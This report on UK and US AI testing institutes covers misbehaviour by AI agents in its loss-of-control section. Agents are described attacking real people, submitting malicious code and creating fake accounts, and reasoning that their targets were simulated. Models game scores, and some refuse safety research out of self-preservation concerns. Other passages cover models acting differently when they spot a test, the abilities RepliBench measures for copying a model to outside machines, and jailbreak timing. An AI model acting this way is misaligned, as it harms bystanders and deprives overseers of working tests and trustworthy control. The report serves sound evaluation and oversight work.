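The UK institute has published the most detailed government results on American models' hacking ability. The US institute also published some before it was renamed. The two institutes released joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In the o1 evaluation, the American testers used Cybench as their hacking benchmark (NIST, 2024).

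The center's later reports on Chinese models include American models' hacking scores only for comparison, and most of its other evaluations are not public. Outsiders usually have to read an American company's system card to learn how the company rates its model's hacking ability.

OpenAI's card for its GPT-6.2 models, published on 17 November 2026, rates both Astra and the cheaper Sol as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of OpenAI's framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

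The UK institute said its results support the rating for Astra. Zero Energy is most relevant to the second criterion and is weaker evidence for the first, because the range was simulated and covered only one system. The UK test did not include GPT-6.2 Sol, so it offers no independent check on that model's rating.

According to the card, OpenAI planned to offer the more permissive version of the model only to approved security users, with monitoring. The institute tested a pre-release version with the hacking safeguards off, so its results don't show how easily an ordinary customer could get the same help.

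### Why the security framing suited this work

Testing models for hacking ability began before the governments renamed their institutes. The UK institute has tracked this ability since 2023 and published its first technical results on it in May 2024.

People outside the AI safety field also use the results. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's design and publishes advice for businesses that draws on the institute's findings. Its response to the December results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was addressed to all organizations, not just those that build AI. Defenders can also use the same abilities directly. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of the institute's own cloud systems.

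The results matter for offense too. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting British ones. A government that does both wants to know what the best models can do, whatever it thinks about AI safety.

The security framing's contribution is harder to judge. Models' hacking ability rose so quickly in 2026 that governments would probably have paid for these tests under any name. The framing may have helped mainly by settling priorities inside a small institute, since nobody had to argue that hacking belonged in its mandate.

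Keeping the tests difficult enough remains a problem despite political support. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying they had expected it to last much longer. If models keep improving at this pace, the institute will have to build harder ranges faster, or prepare several at once, to tell one generation of models from the next.

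## How do the institutes test for biological and chemical weapons risk?

The institutes test for this risk with harmless substitutes for weapons work: written questions, laboratory planning tasks, and trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. By 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts on the UK institute's written tests. How much a model helps a beginner do hands-on laboratory work is much less certain.

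### Testing without building a weapon

Testers can find out whether a model can hack by letting it attack a simulated network. They can't run the equivalent test for biological weapons, which would mean giving the model to half of a group of volunteers and comparing how many in each half produced a lethal agent. Even written test materials can be dangerous, because an accurate answer key to questions about making a weapon would amount to instructions.

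Testers therefore split an attacker's work into tasks and test AI models on the ones that legitimate scientists also do. A vaccine researcher, for example, also plans experiments, follows protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and works out why something failed.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Whether a beginner could use the answers |
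| Protocol writing | Whether the model can produce a workable plan | Whether a beginner could carry it out |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment | Whether a beginner would notice the failure and describe it well |
| Trial on paper | Whether people plan better with the model | Whether they could do the practical work |
| Trial in a laboratory | Whether people do the practical work better | Whether the result applies to newer models or to a real weapon |

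The chance of an attack also depends on whether anyone attempts one, gets the materials and avoids the police. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefense for about 15 years.

### Models against PhD-level experts

The UK institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Its December 2025 trends report gave models' results relative to the experts' scores, so "60 percent better" means 1.6 times the experts' score, not 60 points higher. The model scores below are converted from those figures.

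| Test | Experts' score | Best models' approximate score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | Early 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

The experts' low scores reflect how hard the questions are, and probably how many subjects they cover. The institute also counted some people without doctorates as experts, such as professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A specialist in one area of biology may know little about another, so a model can beat the average expert and still know less than a specialist in the relevant area. But a would-be attacker usually can't consult that specialist, and could find a model that knows a fair amount about everything useful.

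An AI grader marks each protocol that a model writes out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute had people carry out some of them in a laboratory, which is a valuable check because an AI grader might give a high score to a plan that reads well but doesn't work. Models did worse at a longer design task. They could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

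### What a trial with people can prove

Uplift, or how much a model helps people, is closer to what governments want to know. Measuring it takes a controlled trial, and small trials leave a lot of doubt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers recruit 40 people with no laboratory experience and assign them at random to two groups of 20. Everyone attempts the same harmless procedure with the internet to help, and one group also has a model. Four people succeed without the model (20 percent) and eight succeed with it (40 percent). The model seems to have doubled the success rate. The standard error of the 20-point difference is

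√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.14

An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −8 points to +48. The results are therefore consistent with the model slightly hindering people or more than tripling their success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 11 and 29 points, which would be clear evidence of uplift.

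Uplift is harder to detect when few people succeed at the task. If a model raised the success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, it would double the number of people able to do the task, but a trial with 200 people in each group would produce only about two successes without the model and four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Officials could therefore be badly wrong if they took "no significant uplift" to mean that a model is safe.

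The UK institute reported that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would imply about 54 percent in the other group.

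That was a test of planning, though. In a 2025 trial of practical work, the research organization Active Site did not find that models helped novices. People often attribute such results to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from doing the work by hand. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

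This makes the 2025 result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than a chatbot can teach manual skill. It doesn't prove that a newer model would have changed the outcome. AISI has said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped, since persistent people may ask more questions and do better work.

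A trial can take so long to organize that the models it tests may be out of date by the time the results appear. RAND interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) documents solutions that include standardized libraries of tasks, which would save each team from inventing its own.

### The American benchmark and draft guidance

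The US center's main recent contribution on chemical risk is DualChem, a benchmark that the data and testing company Scale AI published on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry whose answers could be used for legitimate research or for harm. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and the center and other government specialists advised on their scope and categories. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry, and Scale kept the questions away from models so that none could train on them.

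DualChem measures how accurately a model answers, whether it recognizes that a question has a harmful use, and how closely its danger ratings match experts' ratings. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50 percent accuracy, with the best reaching about 67 percent. Models often recognized the risk in a question and answered it anyway, and their danger ratings matched the experts' only weakly. Sehwag (2026) concludes in *Introducing DualChem* that refusals alone may not be enough protection when a question has both good and bad uses.

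Scale also ran an uplift test on people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who are not complete beginners. Participants scored about 32 percent unaided and about 48 percent with a model. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so the 16-point gain could be as uncertain as the one in the invented trial. The assisted group also scored about the same as the average model did on its own, so participants could have got much the same result by simply copying the model's answers. This makes the test weaker evidence of practical help than a laboratory trial.

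The center's other new publication is a draft guide for evaluators on measuring uplift, NIST Special Publication 2400-801. The center announced it on 24 November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is taking comments until February. The draft does not assess any model. "Uplift" in its title does not necessarily mean help with weapons, since CAISI used the word in March for gains in workforce productivity.

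The draft follows one on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026. Agreed methods for measuring uplift would be useful because evaluators now use the word for exam scores, written plans and practical work. CAISI has warned about this kind of problem, where evaluators claim that a test measures a broad ability when it measures something narrower.

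### How long safeguards hold

A model that knows enough to help an attacker may still refuse. The UK institute tests these refusals by having specialists look for a universal attack and recording how long they take. Its trends report compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

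The comparison is good evidence that developers can make biological safeguards much harder to break, and it fits the improvement the institute saw in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. But the factor of 40 comes from only two systems, and it compares the time needed to look up an attack with the time needed to invent one. Seven hours is also not long for someone planning a weapon, although a novice would probably need far more time than an expert. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

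AISI found universal attacks on every system it tested. The answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Protection was usually weaker outside biology, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the effort a company puts into its defenses matters more than how capable its model is.

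Users can strip the refusals and filters from open-weight models, so one alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on models that specialize in proteins. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but that further training could restore what the filtering had removed.

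### Agents that rebuild biological tools

Some developers of specialized biological AI tools keep the code private and give access only to approved users. This restriction fails if a general-purpose AI agent can rebuild the tool from a published paper. The UK institute and SecureBio tested that possibility with ReproBAIT, which gives an agent training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and no internet access. The agent sees either the paper's abstract or the whole paper, and the testers score the tool it builds as a percentage of the original's performance.

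All four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, a closed-source program for designing molecules. On ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein design tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 percent with the full paper and 101 percent with only the abstract, so withholding the details would have provided little protection. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached 97.7 percent in its best attempt. An average attempt at ProteinMPNN cost $19.22.

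The agents had optimized for a single score, so a result above 100 percent doesn't mean they built a better tool. They may also have remembered published code from their training. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found moderate evidence of this, but could not determine how much it had helped.

No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 percent on it, but had submitted a tool that looked up known structures instead. The testers caught this by comparing its output with a public database. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do without their safeguards.

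### Secret work and signs of growth

The center can draw on national laboratory specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements with companies allow classified testing. Public documents don't show how much biological and chemical work either arrangement produces. Britain's AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Its Chem-Bio team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

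Britain's testing capacity grew after its institute was renamed, at least in the range of methods. The institute was comparing models with biologists by early 2024, and by October 2026 it was also testing agents that build scientific tools and safeguards for specialized biological models.

The American work looks more continuous. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its misuse guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A month later, still under its old name, it signed the research agreement behind DualChem. The renamed center completed that project, added biology questions to its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, and then issued the uplift draft. But the agreement took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, DualChem, and an outside company ran the study.

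The largest new British commitment in this field is for defense against biological threats, not for testing models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent nonprofit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, model credits and access. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It is part of a wider initiative that includes the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm.

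## What research on loss of control and alignment did the UK institute do after its renaming?

The UK institute expanded its work on loss of control after February 2025. It measured whether models could copy themselves to new computers and tested whether they misbehaved without being asked to. It also led a fund that has supported 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Its findings have affected what companies disclose, but there is little public evidence that they have affected which models companies release.

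### Loss of control under a security title

The AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda listed autonomous systems among its six risk areas. This area covers systems "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight" and misuse that escalates out of control. The institute chose its risk areas by the severity of the harm, so a model acting against its developer's wishes qualified on the same basis as criminal use of a chatbot.

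UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the security risks the institute is trying to reduce, alongside misuse by adversaries.

Some of this work fits easily under "security", since a model that copied itself off a company's servers would have to get past many of the same defenses as a human thief. The Alignment team's plans are much further from what a security agency normally does, and would have been an obvious candidate for cuts if ministers had wanted to confine the institute to hackers and terrorists. The team wants to combine mathematical proof with experiments to ensure that AI systems stay honest as they advance past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability at most intellectual work, to superintelligence. UK AISI wrote in a post about the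 agenda that no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI.

### Can a model copy itself?

In spring 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a benchmark that tests the separate abilities a model would need to copy itself to outside computers. The team adapted fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in which engineers start with an accident and work backward through everything that would have to happen first.

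UK AISI's *RepliBench* describes 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, although a diagram in the same post gives 86. They cover four abilities.

| Ability | Example task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights (its trained parameters) | Copy protected weights to another server | Struggled against realistic defenses |
| Obtaining money and computing | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Good with cloud accounts, but failed every identity check |
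| Installing copies on new machines | Make a copy that can then copy itself | Struggled |
| Staying in place | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled |

The best of the seven models had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. That sounds more impressive than it is. If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

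1 − (1 − p)^10

If each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 52 percent. Counting ten attempts makes sense if failures have no consequences for the model, but a system trying to escape might get only one attempt before somebody noticed.

Other results suggest that the scores understate what the models could do, since a model that avoids a task may still be able to do it. Some models reported finishing tasks they had never started. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

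On 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models by summer 2025, according to AISI's December 2025 trends report. Models were still best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to them. The average success rate therefore overstates how close they were to completing the whole process. Even a model with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would get through all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6^4), if it had one try at each and the stages were independent. Models have become much better at hacking since summer 2025, when the data end, so the latest ones would probably score higher.

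RepliBench measures whether models are able to copy themselves. AISI's report was more reassuring about whether they try to, as the institute had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. It had also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for **sandbagging**, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Models could sandbag when told to, but the search found none that reasoned openly about doing it unprompted. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

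### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies use their own models as research assistants. A model that secretly sabotaged safety research could make later models more dangerous, and the sabotage might look like ordinary mistakes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for such sabotage: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

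The researchers placed each model in a simulated AI company and gave it a job that might conflict with its own preferences, such as writing training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. They varied whether the job was to change the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model worked alone or had a simulated user to talk to. Each job gave the model chances to do worse work than it could.

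The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people read a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms.

Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, refused to help surprisingly often. They often wrote that they were uncomfortable with the research, for instance because self-preservation was sometimes valid or because models should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to taking part in their own training without human oversight. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the institute's own staff format text that described the test scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, since the researcher knows about it and can do the work another way. But a model that chooses which safety research to help with still has some influence over that research, and the effect would be greater at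 companies that rely heavily on such models.

A bigger difficulty is that models may behave well because they recognize a test. The team compared its simulated coding sessions with real ones by the institute's staff. On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the two apart. The best was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They identified the sabotage scenarios more easily. Without any prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it reasoned before answering. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases, or 17.1 percent with reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence because the testers couldn't read its full reasoning.

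Souly and colleagues argue that some of this suspicion may not spoil the results. If a task's sensitive nature makes a model suspicious in a test, it should do so in real use too, and the model should behave the same way in both. This is a fair point for tasks that models already do at AI companies, but it is weaker for high-stakes tasks that nobody has yet given them, because there is no real behavior to compare. The team also accepted that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it.

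### When models cheat or attack strangers

In 2026 the institute found much clearer misbehavior in its hacking tests, where it had not been looking for sabotage. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from 475 runs of each of five models. Cheating meant going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
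|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. When the institute later asked the models about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

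A week after that report, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The data came from the attacks on real people that led the institute to pause its riskiest hacking tests. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those 10 runs, out of 43 it made in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

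In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The institute said the attack caused no real-world harm.

This could have been an honest mistake. The task was to break into a simulated network, the agents had internet access, and Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in the same tests, pointed out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. The institute also listed this as a possible cause.

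Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation. They took the working summary that Mythos 5 would have relied on just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

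With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence in the summary. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The last result comes from 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The model was also not quite disobeying a user, because developers and users normally give orders in their own instructions, not in a model's summary of its earlier work. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is harder to dismiss. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

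Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In one typical case, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, some of its errors should have favored the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which a model convinces itself that its plan is acceptable. In many attacks, however, the models never considered possible harm at all.

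Recognizing a test can affect behavior in either direction. Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated, and attacked them. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the experiment, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or this awareness made newer models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because the model was wrong about where it was and the people were real.

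The institute based a test for new models on the incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran it through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack outsiders. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The institute had switched off the filters designed to block such activity.

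OpenAI, by contrast, called Astra better aligned than Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Both sets of results may be right, since a model can improve in the situations its developer tests and get worse in others. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's 0 percent figure would get the wrong idea about Astra.

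### What a safety case argues

A **safety case** is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Before the renaming, UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* announced a program on safety cases, focused on loss of control. The institute's researchers mostly write sketches of these cases, which set out what a developer would have to show and where evidence is missing.

The simplest kind argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The institute designed RepliBench partly to supply evidence for such arguments. A company that wanted to show that its model won't spread across the internet could reason as follows:

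1. To spread by itself, a model must obtain its weights, get money or computing, install copies and keep them running.
2. RepliBench tests the skills each of these requires, in conditions easier than the real world.
3. The testers got the best performance the model is capable of.
4. The model fails at installing copies and keeping them running.
5. It is therefore unlikely to spread by itself.

Each step can fail. The list in the first step might leave out a route, such as a person who helps the model. The third step is doubtful whenever models avoid tasks, as some did in 2025. The fourth may no longer hold when a new model comes out. In spring 2025, the institute already expected scores on its identity check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the tests.

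Low scores on RepliBench can be good evidence of safety, because failing at a single necessary skill is enough to support the conclusion that a model cannot replicate autonomously. High scores are only a warning, since a model that passes every task might still be unable to combine the skills while avoiding detection.

Once a model has the abilities it would need to escape, a developer needs a different argument, such as that the model would not try. The institute's Alignment team concentrates on honesty, because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge it. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (settled into a stable result). It then needs separate evidence that the training did converge. Such a proof would cover situations that no tester had thought of, but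 it would be worthless if its assumptions didn't hold for real models.

In 2025 the institute published a sketch of an alignment safety case based on debate between models. Such sketches are still far from anything a regulator could rely on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of the field, notes that none of the work on alignment safety cases it cites had been formally peer reviewed.

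### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays outside researchers through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to the official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*. The fund's partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the public research funders UKRI and ARIA, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. DIGIT reported that the project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, along with venture capital from private funders. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress was too slow for the pace of AI development.

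The British government announced the first 60 grants, in eight countries, in February 2026. GovConExec reported that the fund had grown to more than $36.3 million, or about £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund if the total includes it. Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. The winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. They include LawZero, a research nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some partners also run their own part of the program. For example, two projects at the Canadian institute Amii (2026) received their money through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program.

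It isn't clear how much of the £27 million has gone to researchers. Griffin wrote that the first 60 teams received all of it, which would mean an average of £450,000 each, while GovConExec gave the same sum as the size of the whole fund. The fund was still growing in February, and both expected a second round in summer 2026. By August, however, UK AISI said on *The Alignment Project* home page that applications were closed and a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to run other academic grants.

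OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for research on whether systems like theirs can be made safe, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The risk would be greater if they were paying for the institute's tests of their own models, but the project funds research on general questions. OpenAI said it made its grant partly to support work outside the leading companies.

The project sought proposals on scalable oversight, among other subjects. This is the problem of judging an AI system's work when people lack the expertise, money or time to check it. Debate is one possible solution, and it particularly interests the institute because Irving proposed it with colleagues in 2018.

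In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, such as a person, picks the winner. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge without time to check them all can still check the one the opposing system points to. Developers could train both systems to win debates. If pointing out errors is easier than hiding them, each system's best strategy is then to tell the truth, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

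The institute's agenda describes a serious problem with this, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose error neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which of the 1,000 steps is false, and if it has to guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pointing the judge to the false step. In the worst case, the time needed to refute such an argument grows exponentially with its size, while the time needed to produce it grows far more slowly. The institute is optimistic about finding a solution, but thinks it may work only under strict assumptions about stability, meaning roughly that small errors along the way don't change the final answer.

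Judges also make mistakes. If a person answers some small, unknown share ε of questions wrongly, a dishonest debater could steer the debate toward those questions and win. UK AISI has suggested changing the rules so that the debate detects when wrong answers to a share ε of questions could reverse the result. The debate would then end with a result of "uncertain" instead of a winner. This still requires an assumption about how often people are wrong, but a weaker one than assuming they are always right.

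Researchers can test parts of this now. They can give a judge hard questions with known answers, with and without a debate, and see whether the debate makes the judge more accurate. They can also check whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice. In May 2025 the institute listed both as open questions that needed experiments before anyone could rely on a safety case built on debate.

### The share of effort and the effect on companies

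No public document shows how the institute divides its staff or its budget of roughly £60 million a year among these subjects. The 2025 agenda only lists teams. Autonomous systems is one of six risk areas, but Control and Alignment are two of the three teams that work on solutions, and the third works on safeguards. By number of teams, loss of control therefore makes up a larger share of the work on solutions than of the work on measuring risks, though the teams may differ a lot in size. The institute has also made oversight of AI agents a priority, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

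The institute's work has most visibly affected what developers publish. After the July incident, Anthropic gave institute researchers access to Mythos 5's full reasoning, worked with them on the analysis and published its own assessment the same day they published theirs. The institute also agreed to share the records with METR for an independent review. OpenAI included the unfavorable results on GPT-6 Astra in its system card, but Socket found that it left them out of the launch announcement.

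There is much less evidence that the institute's findings changed the models. OpenAI released Astra after the institute found that the model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did. Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but nobody has shown that the institute's findings were the reason, or that the improvement would persist if the model were certain it was not being tested.

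Misalignment is also harder to fix than the safeguard flaws that the institute reported to both companies in 2025. An engineer can patch a filter and have the same testers attack it again within days. If a model's reasoning leads it to attack strangers, its developer may have to retrain it, and the retrained model may also be better at recognizing the test.

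## Who has controlled US testing before release since June 2026, and what may be published?

Since June 2026, the White House and the security agencies have controlled the US government's reviews of AI models before release. The center is one of several bodies that help them. The review rules are not classified, but the White House has refused to publish them. The center still issues guidance on methods and some reports on Chinese models. It has published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024, so outsiders must largely trust the government's tests of American systems.

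### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about defending computer networks, but section 3 provides for a review of powerful AI models before their release. The order gave three officials 60 days to design the review: the Treasury Secretary, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is America's signals intelligence agency, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

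The review depends on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how well a model has to do on it to count as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists interprets the wording to mean that the director also rules on each model, though the wording leaves some doubt.

A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

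Section 3 also includes a promise to industry that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and another provision preserves their powers under existing laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of Commerce and NIST |
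|---|---|---|
| How to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Where to set the threshold for a covered model | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Not among those named |
| How to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, after consulting others | Not among those named |
| Whether to put export controls on a model | Commerce, under separate export law | Commerce decides; NIST has no stated role |

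The order doesn't mention the center. NIST's director helps design the review on the Commerce Secretary's behalf, but the order doesn't list either of them among the officials whom the NSA's director should consult about the threshold. The NSA decides what a score means, but NIST still describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, so a company may well contact it first.

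It makes sense to involve the NSA, which knows more about real attacks than a civilian team of a few dozen people could. The other two leaders, CISA and the Treasury, are harder to justify. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It also argues that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work.

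The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered model under the order's text. The center could still test it under its agreements with five companies, which the order left in place.

### A framework the public can't read

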